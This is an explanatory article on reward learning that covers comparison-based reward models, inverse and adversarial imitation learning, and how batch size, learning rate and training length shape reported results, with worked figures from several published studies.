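# Hyperparameter search ranges in reward learning: how they affect results and how to report them

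## Learned reward functions and the settings chosen before training

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use human judgements or behaviour to infer what an artificial agent should aim for. These methods produce a learned reward function, which researchers fit to human data and use to score states, actions or texts in place of a hand-written reward. Developers use such functions to train language models, and roboticists use them for tasks that people can judge or demonstrate more easily than they can specify. What the function rewards depends on the data and on a few settings that researchers choose before training, above all the batch size (how many examples go into each update of the network), the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's parameters) and the training length. Researchers can try only some of the possible values, so their findings are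 based on the values they tried.

### Why learn a reward at all

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and issues a number, the reward. The rule that picks the actions is the policy, formally a map from states to probability distributions over actions. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less: for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

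$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Training changes the policy so that its expected return goes up.

All of this assumes that the reward is known, which is reasonable for chess, where a win can count as +1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the job will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. A person could watch the robot and assign the rewards directly, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a reward function to human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment,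 and used that function to calculate the rewards.

The learned function is only an estimate of the true reward. Training a policy too hard on the estimate can raise its score while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation. Researchers know the true reward only in experiments that supply it artificially. In experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues hid each benchmark's own reward from the agent and used it to grade the result. In some runs, they had a program answer the comparisons instead of a human.

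### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a consistent mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed their raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A rater could prefer one clip, call it a tie, or declare the pair incomparable, in which case the system dropped it. Three processes ran side by side:

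1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of short segments from the resulting behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to all the comparisons so far, and the updated network supplies the rewards for step 1.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the total predicted reward of segment A. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

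$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and about 0.88 when A's reward is higher by 2. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players predicting who wins.

Training then minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. For one comparison with a clear winner it comes to

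$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{R(\text{rejected}) - R(\text{chosen})}\right)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen segment 2 points higher than the other segment, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. In the second case, the gradient moves the parameters to close that gap and reverse it.

The same formula applies to language models. The two items are responses to one prompt, each response gets a single score, and the fitted network is called a reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use this loss in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. Developers usually collect the comparisons, fit the reward model, and then train the policy (the language model itself) on the reward model's scores, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

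The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it, and comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation before training the policy on them.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Sometimes the available evidence is a recording of someone doing the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms in 2000, works backwards from the behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In outline, the researcher starts with a guess at the reward, finds a policy that does well under it, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations come out ahead. Then the cycle repeats. The problem has no unique answer,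 because many rewards fit the same behaviour. (A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all, since every policy is then optimal.)

The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats preference learning as a search for the same hidden human reward, using preferences as evidence instead of a human's policy.

Adversarial imitation learning borrows its machinery from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to spot them. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, describe the loop. A policy with random initial parameters acts in the environment, and the system stores what happened. A second network, the discriminator, then trains on a mixture of the expert's state-action pairs and the policy's, and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that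 a given pair came from the expert. Finally the policy trains on a reward computed from D, and the loop starts again. One common choice of reward is

$$r(s,a) = -\ln(1 - D(s,a))$$

A pair that the discriminator scores at 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.3, one at 0.5 gets about 0.69, and one at 0.1 gets about 0.11. The policy gets more reward as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. The discriminator therefore has the same role as the reward network in learning from comparisons, except that no person ranks anything.

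### Two learners, two sets of settings

Both routes train a reward learner (the reward model or the discriminator) and a policy learner. Each has its own batch size, learning rate and training length, and the values can differ widely even within one paper. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, both trained language models with PPO. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used a simulated running robot and small grid worlds. In the table, 1e-5 means 0.00001.

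| Work | Reward learner | Policy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | rate 1e-5, batch 512, 1 epoch | rate 1e-6, batch 64, 1 epoch |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7-billion-parameter models | rate 5e-6, batch 64, 1 epoch | rate 7e-6, batch 256, 1 million episodes |
| Orsini and colleagues, best values found | rate 1e-6 or 3e-5, batch 512 (half expert, half policy) | rate 3e-4, batch 256 |
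| McKinney and colleagues, running robot | rate and batch not listed, 5 epochs | rate 3e-4, batch 256, up to 8 million environment steps |
| McKinney and colleagues, grid world | rate 1e-3, 1 epoch per iteration | rate 5e-2, 500,000 environment steps |

No rule of thumb relates the learning rate of the learned reward function to that of the policy. Ivison and colleagues ran the reward model at ten times the policy's learning rate. In the best configuration that Orsini and colleagues found, the policy's rate was 10 or 300 times the discriminator's, depending on how they regularised the discriminator to keep it from overfitting.

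A learning rate of 3e-4 in a paper on reward learning may belong to the policy or to the reward model. Orsini and colleagues found that 3e-4 was the best rate for the policy. It was also the highest of the six rates they tried for the discriminator, where much lower values could do better. McKinney and colleagues list "Learning Rate 0.0003" and "Batch Size 256" for the robot experiments, and both are settings for soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained the policy. Their list for the reward model gives the segment length, the number of comparisons, the iterations, the epochs and the query schedule, but no learning rate or batch size, so a reader could mistake the policy's learning rate for the reward model's.

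Batch sizes are also hard to compare across papers, because the term can refer to different quantities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained their reward model on batches of 64 prompts. Each prompt came with several ranked responses, and every pair of responses makes a comparison, so one batch could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for this kind of training, the policy's batch is 512 responses for each PPO step and 256 for each gradient update within that step. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the reward model's batch size varies between 4 and 128 so that each batch contains a similar amount of text.

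Papers report training length in epochs (passes over the data), gradient updates, environment steps or episodes. Converting between these units requires other details, which a paper may not give. *Secrets of RLHF* gives its reward model's training length in two units, as 1,000 updates and about 1.06 epochs.

The two learners also affect each other. When they train together, the policy generates the behaviour that the reward learner trains on next, so changing the policy's settings changes the reward learner's data. In the other direction, McKinney and colleagues point out that the right learning rate for a policy depends on the scale of its rewards. They normalised the learned reward partly so that one set of policy settings would keep working.

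### Twelve configurations, thirty-six runs

Batch size, learning rate and training length are hyperparameters, which the experimenter sets before training rather than having the network learn them from the data. Many other choices are also hyperparameters. For example, Christiano and colleagues chose to train three reward networks and average them, and to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

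Suppose a researcher has 20,000 comparisons and wants to fit a reward model. She plans to try learning rates of 1e-6, 3e-6 and 1e-5, batch sizes of 64 and 256, and training lengths of one and two epochs. Her search range consists of these values and their spacing (each learning rate is roughly three times the last). A configuration is one complete choice, such as a learning rate of 3e-6 with a batch size of 64 for two epochs, and this range contains 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 of them.

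Training also involves random choices, such as the network's initial parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two runs of the same configuration with different seeds can give different reward models. Our researcher runs each of her 12 configurations with three seeds, which makes 36 runs. Her tuning budget is the 12 configurations and the amount of training she gives each one. Her selection criterion, which she uses to choose the best configuration, is accuracy on comparisons she kept out of training, averaged over the three seeds. She might have chosen a different configuration under another criterion, such as the performance of a policy trained on the reward.

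Changing the batch size in this grid at a fixed number of epochs also changes the number of gradient updates. One epoch at batch size 256 takes about 78 updates, and two epochs at batch size 64 take 625. The grid also covers only the reward learner. Crossing it with a 12-configuration grid for the policy learner would take 144 combinations and 432 runs, which helps to explain why many papers search the hyperparameters of one learner and use customary values for the other.

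A grid search tries every combination of the listed values. A random search samples each configuration at random from the stated ranges. In hand tuning, a person tries a value, looks at the result and decides what to try next.

Researchers in reward learning have used grid search, random search and manual tuning. Malik and colleagues crossed three learning rates (1e-6, 3e-6 and 2e-5) with one, two and three epochs in their first experiments on reward models. Orsini and colleagues ran a random search on a scale that few groups could afford. Their first round covered 57 hyperparameters and more than 120,000 trained agents. After removing the clearly poor options, they ran a second round with 43 hyperparameters and more than 250,000 agents. They fixed the batch size at 256 in the second round and varied it in a separate experiment. Christiano and colleagues took the policy's settings from earlier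 work on ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only the exploration bonus by hand. Stiennon and colleagues chose the reward model's learning rate from a sweep of at least seven values, but chose the policy's from "small amounts of experimentation" and a rough extrapolation from model size.

Each of these searches ends with a configuration that worked, and often with a remark about how much the choice mattered. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote that their reward model did not seem very sensitive to changes of up to 50% in the learning rate. Around their value of 9e-6, that means roughly 4.5e-6 to 1.35e-5, a threefold range, whereas the grid of Malik and colleagues spans a factor of twenty. The invented researcher has also tested a limited set of configurations. If her reward model beats a rival in all 12, she knows something about those 12, but she still has to work out what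 she can conclude about the method, which other people will run with other batch sizes, at other learning rates and for longer.

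## How batch size, learning rate and training length affect reward models trained on comparisons

When a reward model trains on comparisons, the learning rate sets the size of each update, while batch size and training length set the number of updates:

$$U = \frac{E \times N}{B}$$

where U is the number of updates, E the number of epochs, N the number of examples in the dataset and B the batch size.

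With 60,000 comparisons and a batch size of 120, one epoch takes 500 updates. Halving the batch size or adding a second epoch doubles that to 1,000, but the two changes can give different results. If the batch size is halved, the network still trains on each comparison once, but each update averages the gradient over 60 comparisons instead of 120, which makes the random error about 1.4 times as large. A second epoch repeats every comparison, so the network could memorise the labels.

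The formula also means that batch size can't be tested on its own. The dataset has a fixed size, so any change in B requires a change in U or E. If batches of 60 beat batches of 120 after one epoch, the cause could be the noisier gradients or the extra 500 updates. Stopping the small-batch run at 500 updates wouldn't isolate the effect of batch size, because that run would have seen only half of the comparisons.

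### How far the parameters can move

The effect of the learning rate depends on the number of updates. Many researchers train reward models with the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign then moves by about the learning rate at each update, regardless of the gradient's size. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough upper limit on how far any parameter can move. Doubling the rate and halving the number of updates keeps this limit the same but makes each step larger.

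In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes to measure how much a policy gains from more preference data. Every run lasted one epoch. The table compares some of their runs with the reward model from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper.

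| Run | Examples | Batch size | Updates | Learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 prompts | 64 prompts | about 516 | 0.0026 |
| Aouad and colleagues, smallest dataset | 600 comparisons | 600 comparisons | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Aouad and colleagues, pilot at 2e-6 | 75,000 comparisons | 600 comparisons | 125 | 0.00025 |
| Aouad and colleagues, pilot at 1e-5 | 75,000 comparisons | 600 comparisons | 125 | 0.00125 |
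| Aouad and colleagues, largest dataset | 300,000 comparisons | 600 comparisons | 500 | 0.005 |

Ouyang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 9e-6 and lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value, so it averaged about 5e-6. Aouad and colleagues used a similar rate, 1e-5, but kept it constant. Over a similar number of updates, the parameters in their largest run could move about twice as far as those of Ouyang and colleagues.

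The smallest dataset has 600 comparisons, so a batch size of 600 gives a single update. The largest dataset has 500 times as many comparisons and also gives 500 times as many updates. A reward model trained on the smallest dataset may do badly because 600 comparisons contain little information, or because its scores have barely changed from their random starting values.

The same ambiguity can arise when researchers filter their data. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity. They extracted the principles from written feedback and kept those on which three annotators agreed closely enough in meaning. Strict, middle and loose thresholds left 11,000, 33,000 and 95,000 samples, and the resulting models scored 81.9, 83.6 and 82.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Wang and colleagues attribute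 the middle threshold's higher score to a trade-off between the quantity and quality of the data. They may well be right, but at a constant batch size and number of epochs, the loosest filter also means more than eight times as many updates as the strictest, so training length could explain some of the difference.

### The gradient of the comparison loss

Write d for the score gap in one comparison, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. The loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), and its derivative with respect to the gap is

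$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dd} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{d}} = -(1 - p)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = -(1 - p)\left[\nabla_\theta r(\text{chosen}) - \nabla_\theta r(\text{rejected})\right]$$

A step against this gradient raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The factor 1 − p sets the comparison's weight in the update. It is close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, and shrinks towards 0 as the chosen response's score rises far above the rejected one's.

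| Score gap d | p | Loss | Weight 1 − p | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | no |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | tie |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | yes |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 | yes |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | yes |

Accuracy is the share of pairs with a gap above zero, so it is the same for the last three rows. The loss, however, falls sevenfold between a gap of 2 and a gap of 4, and it never reaches zero. Once a network orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the training loss. The scores therefore grow until training stops, unless something else, such as weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero), limits their growth.

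Wrong or contradictory labels do supply a best scale. Take a simplified model that orders a fraction a of the pairs correctly and has a gap of the same size g on all of them. Its average loss is

$$L(g) = a\log(1 + e^{-g}) + (1 - a)\log(1 + e^{g})$$

which is lowest at g = log(a/(1 − a)). Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who had supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy. At a = 0.724, the best gap is about 0.96 and the loss is 0.59. If the gap grows to 4, the loss rises to 1.12, and accuracy is still 72.4%. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so the overconfident model is worse than an ignorant one by this measure.

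This helps explain what happens when training runs too long. The training labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so the training set contains many labels that another labeler would have reversed. A large network can still fit those labels by memorising them. As its accuracy on the training pairs approaches 100%, larger gaps between the two responses' scores keep lowering the training loss. The model still makes mistakes on pairs outside the training set, but now with large gaps. The validation loss (the loss on comparisons kept out of training) therefore climbs, while accuracy on the same comparisons may hardly change.

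### What a change of scale does

The scale of the scores makes no difference to someone who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It does matter in policy training. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from. Multiplying the reward by a constant c gives

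$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \beta\,\text{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\text{KL}\right)$$

so a reward model whose scores have doubled has the same effect as a penalty half as strong. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by the labelers averaged zero. A shift like this leaves the scale as training produced it. Two of their reward models with equal accuracy but different training lengths could therefore have needed different values of β.

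Comparisons leave the zero point undetermined, and it can also differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that a score of −14.5 from a Bradley-Terry model is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. Their own models answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response satisfies a principle, and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", which gives zero a fixed meaning. Fitting yes/no labels by log loss still pushes the scores to grow, because the loss on a correctly labelled response keeps falling as that difference widens.

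Longer training can also distort the scores in ways that a single multiplier would not capture. A comparison label records which response a person preferred but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the motivating example of a choice between a safe action with a mediocre outcome and a risky action that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. The right choice depends on how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a slight preference and a strong one the same weight if the model's current score gap is the same for both.

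To measure whether a model has learned these strengths, Kaufmann and colleagues define the Pearson Distance Correlation. Take two random items, calculate the absolute difference between their true utilities and the absolute difference between their learned scores, and correlate the two quantities over many such pairs:

$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\left(|u(X) - u(X')|,\ |\hat{u}(X) - \hat{u}(X')|\right)$$

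A value of 1 means that the learned distances are proportional to the true ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the PDC, but it can change the validation loss a great deal. The PDC falls if training widens some gaps more than others for reasons unrelated to the true preference, and memorising could plausibly do this. Calculating the PDC exactly requires the true utilities, so it is possible only in artificial experiments.

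ResponseRank changes the loss by ranking comparisons from the same annotator from strongest to weakest preference, using a rough signal of strength such as how quickly the annotator answered. Each ranking ends with an extra item whose score is fixed at 0, and the network is trained to reproduce the ranking with its score gaps. For a ranking with only one comparison, the loss reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry, but with two the gradient is different. Suppose both comparisons have a score gap of 2, but the annotator answered one much faster. Bradley-Terry would widen both gaps, with a weight of 0.12 each. The ranking loss widens the gap on the fast answer with a weight of 0.53 and narrows the gap on the slow one with a weight of 0.35.

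Batch size also matters for ResponseRank because all the comparisons in a ranking have to be in the same batch. Small batches force the program to split long rankings, and the loss can't compare preference strengths across the pieces. In experiments on synthetic data with a small network, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry baseline with 61% to 83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in those times, not just from the different loss.

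### Where the one-epoch rule came from

The standard advice has been to train reward models for a single epoch. One of the main sources for this is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in which Ouyang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch. They found that moderate changes to the learning rate made little difference, but that "multiple epochs quickly overfit the model to the training data" and the validation loss clearly got worse. They don't list the learning rates they tried for the reward model, though the same appendix gives the number they tried for the supervised models (seven for the smaller models and five for the largest).

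Ouyang and colleagues' reward model also overfitted within one epoch when they shuffled all the comparison pairs into one dataset. Labelers had ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so the model trained on the same response in up to eight separate updates per epoch. The researchers then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Each response now contributed to only one update per epoch, and validation accuracy and validation loss both improved a lot.

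A batch of 64 prompts with nine responses each holds 2,304 comparisons and produces one update. Shuffled into batches of 64, the same comparisons would produce 36 updates, still in one epoch. Grouping the comparisons by prompt reduced the number of times the network updated on the same text, which seems to explain the overfitting better than the epoch count does. This case also shows that overfitting can reduce accuracy as well as spread the scores further apart.

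Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each prompt and paired them so that each response appeared in exactly one comparison. This avoids the hidden repetition that caused problems for Ouyang and colleagues. But each batch of 600 comparisons covers only two prompts, and comparisons about the same prompt have a lot in common, so the gradient is probably noisier than it would be with 600 unrelated comparisons.

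Training reward models for one epoch became common practice. Malik and colleagues list six works from 2022 to 2024 that did this, including the Llama 2 paper and a study of reward overfitting by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao. They also note that several groups had since released strong reward models trained for two or more epochs without publishing the experiments behind that choice.

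### Fifteen reward models on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran the experiment themselves, starting mainly from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained most of the reward models in this sweep on a mixture of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. As a check, they changed the data to the Skywork mixture, 80,000 comparisons curated from existing datasets, and the base model to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They scored each reward model by its average over the six domains of RewardBench 2, most of which require the model to pick the one good response out of four.

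| Base model, data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu mixture | 1e-6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu mixture | 3e-6 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu mixture | 2e-5 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork mixture | 3e-6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu mixture | 3e-6 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch added 2.9 points at a learning rate of 1e-6 and 3.5 points at 3e-6. At 2e-5, it lowered the score by 2.7 points, and a third epoch lowered it by another 3.1. The one-epoch rule held only at the highest rate, so someone testing fewer rates could have confirmed or rejected it, depending on which rates they chose.

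The learning rate also appears to matter more with longer training. On the Tulu mixture, the gap between the best and worst rates grows from 4.4 points after one epoch to 12.1 points after three.

Some of the differences are too small to be good evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, which scored 60.0 and 59.1. Another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9. Since runs of the same configuration can differ by about a point, the gain of 0.3 from a second epoch on Qwen is not evidence of an improvement, and the gain of 1.1 on the Skywork data is doubtful. The changes of about three points on the Tulu mixture are less likely to be noise, though each compares only one run per setting.

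Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs puts the nine runs on the Tulu base and mixture into a striking order:

| Learning rate × epochs (in millionths) | Configuration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e-6, 1 epoch | 57.2 |
| 2 | 1e-6, 2 epochs | 60.1 |
| 3 | 1e-6, 3 epochs | 60.0 |
| 3 | 3e-6, 1 epoch | 60.0 |
| 6 | 3e-6, 2 epochs | 63.5 |
| 9 | 3e-6, 3 epochs | 61.9 |
| 20 | 2e-5, 1 epoch | 55.6 |
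| 40 | 2e-5, 2 epochs | 52.9 |
| 60 | 2e-5, 3 epochs | 49.8 |

The scores rise to a peak at a product of 6 and then fall. The two configurations with a product of 3 have the same score, although one has a third of the other's learning rate and three times its training length. One would expect this if the total distance the parameters can travel matters more than either setting alone. Nine runs are too few to establish a general rule, and Malik and colleagues don't propose one.

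The Skywork runs suggest that distance isn't the only factor. The Skywork mixture is less than a third of the size of the Tulu mixture, so if the batch size was the same, three epochs of it involve fewer updates than one epoch of the Tulu mixture. If only the number of updates mattered, the Skywork scores should have kept rising through the third epoch, as the Tulu scores did between one epoch and two, but they levelled off. Repeating the data may have done some harm of its own, or the Skywork data may have a different optimum. Malik and colleagues give no batch size for their reward models, so the number of updates is unknown.

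After this sweep, they dropped three epochs and tried one and two in the rest of their experiments. They report the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, and eight of the 18 were trained for two epochs. These results make two epochs worth trying but don't justify replacing the old rule.

### The sweep from 2e-6 to 4e-5

Aouad and colleagues trained for one epoch and searched only the learning rate. In preliminary sweeps, they found that training worked over a broad range, from 2e-6 to 4e-5, which they describe as consistent with the findings of Ouyang and colleagues. They then compared 2e-6 with 1e-5 in pilot runs on 75,000 comparisons, using the loss on 512 validation comparisons from 64 other prompts to choose between them. The higher rate gave a lower loss every time, so they used it in all the main experiments, for all three model sizes.

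They do not report the losses, so readers can't tell how much better 1e-5 was. Learning rates can also all have "worked" without working equally well. Malik and colleagues could have said that their own range "worked", because their reward model trained for one epoch at 2e-5 scored 55.6, far above the 25% expected from random guessing in most domains. That score was still 4.4 points below that of the model trained at 3e-6.

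Both pilots lasted 125 updates, in which a parameter could move only a fifth as far at 2e-6 as at 1e-5. For parameters to be able to move as far at the lower rate in one epoch, Aouad and colleagues would have needed 375,000 comparisons, more than their largest dataset contained. The pilots therefore support 1e-5 for short runs. They don't show whether it is also the better rate after 500 updates, or after one, and the paper describes no pilots at other dataset sizes.

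The validation loss may also have favoured the higher rate because it widened the gaps between scores faster, which has little to do with ordering responses well. A new reward model's scores are almost unrelated to quality, and early in training the loss falls both because the order improves and because the gaps widen. A run with a very low learning rate can therefore order responses well and still have a poor loss, because its gaps are too narrow.

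### Whether the findings conflict

Ouyang and colleagues found that extra epochs made validation loss worse, whereas Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch could improve scores on RewardBench 2. Validation loss rises when a model makes the same mistakes with larger gaps between its scores. RewardBench 2 results mostly depend on which response gets the highest score. One domain, for questions with several correct answers, also depends on the size of the gaps, but only relative to other gaps within the same question, so doubling every score would not change the result in any domain. A second epoch could therefore worsen a model's validation loss and still improve its benchmark score.

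Ouyang and colleagues found this pattern in their supervised language models. They trained the models for 16 epochs, even though the models overfitted on validation loss after one, because further training improved the scores that the reward model and people gave to the models' outputs. They did not report a similar check for the reward model.

Malik and colleagues tested learning rates of 3e-6 and 2e-5, almost a factor of seven apart, and nothing in between. Ouyang and colleagues used 9e-6 and Aouad and colleagues used 1e-5, which both fall in that gap. If the pattern in the product of learning rate and epochs held there, one epoch at 9e-6 would give close to the best performance, about the same as three epochs at 3e-6, and a second epoch would make it much worse. Ouyang and colleagues would then have been right to stop after one epoch at their learning rate, and Malik and colleagues right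 to continue at theirs. This is a guess, because it applies a pattern from one model and dataset to another.

Differences in the data are another reason to expect different results, because a dataset with fewer contradictory labels leaves less to memorise in a second epoch. About 40 contractors labelled the data for Ouyang and colleagues, and any two of them disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. GPT-4o judged the whole Tulu mixture, and may well have contradicted itself less often than the contractors contradicted each other. Aouad and colleagues trained most of their reward models on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which were perfectly consistent apart from random choices between exact ties.

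Aouad and colleagues preferred a learning rate of 1e-5 to 2e-6, while Malik and colleagues did better at 3e-6 than at 2e-5. These results are compatible, because the best rate could lie anywhere between 3e-6 and 1e-5 in both setups. The best rate could also be lower in the longer runs, as one pass over the Tulu mixture covers 3.6 times as many comparisons as one of the pilots. Model size may also matter, since the largest model Aouad and colleagues trained had half as many parameters as Tulu 3 8B. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned their supervised models, they settled on a rate of 9.65e-6 for models of up to 6 billion parameters and about half that for the one with 175 billion.

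Batch size has the least evidence of these settings. None of these three groups reports changing only the reward model's batch size, and the regrouping by Ouyang and colleagues changed the composition of the batches and the number of updates at the same time. A small experiment would do much to resolve the dispute about epochs. Researchers could train the Tulu base model on the Tulu mixture at a learning rate of 9e-6, for one epoch and for two, with a stated batch size and several seeds, and record both validation loss and benchmark accuracy. If the loss rose in the second epoch but accuracy held, the choice of measure would explain most of the disagreement. If accuracy also fell, the learning rate would be the likelier explanation.

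## Sensitivity when rewards are learned from demonstrations

A reward model trained on comparisons usually learns from a fixed dataset. In adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator and the policy train together, and each keeps changing the other's task. A learning rate that works for one may therefore stop working when the other's learning rate changes.

### How each network changes the other's task

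Suppose the expert meets a situation x with frequency ρ_E(x) and the policy meets it with frequency ρ_π(x). A perfectly trained discriminator that saw equal amounts of data from both would output

$$D^*(x) = \frac{\rho_E(x)}{\rho_E(x) + \rho_\pi(x)}$$

If the expert meets x twice as often as the policy does, D is 2/3 and the reward −ln(1 − D) is about 1.10. Once the policy meets x as often as the expert, D is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.69, more than a third lower, although the demonstrations have not changed. If the policy imitated the expert perfectly, the reward would be 0.69 in every situation, and a new policy could learn nothing from it.

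Real discriminators are not perfectly trained, and their learning rate determines what kind of error they make. One that learns too fast can memorise a small set of demonstrations and give almost everything the policy does a probability near zero. Two actions with D at 0.4 and 0.6 get rewards of 0.51 and 0.92, but two at 0.001 and 0.002 get about 0.001 and 0.002. The better action still gets a higher reward, but the gap is about 400 times smaller, so the policy has very little to learn from. A discriminator that learns too slowly gives rewards based on what the policy used to do. Because both problems depend on how fast the policy is learning, the right discriminator learning rate depends on the policy's learning rate.

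The reward formula matters here too. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method, uses ln D − ln(1 − D). Under this formula, the reward gap between the actions at D = 0.001 and D = 0.002 is 0.69, not much less than the 0.81 between those at D = 0.4 and D = 0.6.

Many implementations also train a critic, a network that estimates the return that follows an action. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe two coupled optimisation problems, one between policy and discriminator and one between policy and critic. Their program stores past experience in a replay buffer and recalculates its rewards with the latest discriminator, so every discriminator update changes the returns the critic is trained to predict. They call the whole system "severely prone to instabilities and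 highly sensitive to hyper-parameters".

### The half-million-agent study

The main evidence on how much the settings matter comes from Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five tasks, simulated robots walk, run or hop. In the other five, a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Human operators supplied the demonstrations for one door task and one hammer task, and trained reinforcement learning agents supplied the rest. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the researchers kept only every twentieth state-action pair to make imitation harder.

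In the first round of their random search, Orsini and colleagues drew 12,083 configurations of 57 hyperparameters for each task. In the second, they drew 25,334 configurations of 43 hyperparameters for each task. They picked each value independently from a short list. The lists included four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of regularising the discriminator, plus the option of no regularisation. Each agent's score was the average of ten evaluations during training, each over 50 episodes, so agents that learned quickly scored higher. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the demonstrator.

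They analysed these scores in two ways. The first was to compute the 95th percentile score among all runs that share one value, such as a discriminator learning rate of 1e-6. This estimates the score a researcher could expect after fixing that value and tuning everything else by random search over about 13 configurations. The second was to divide a value's share of the best 5% of runs by its share of all runs. Each of the six discriminator learning rates accounts for about a sixth of all runs, so a rate that accounted for a third of the best runs would have a ratio of 2. Both analyses focus on the highest scores, so a value that fails in most configurations can still do well in them.

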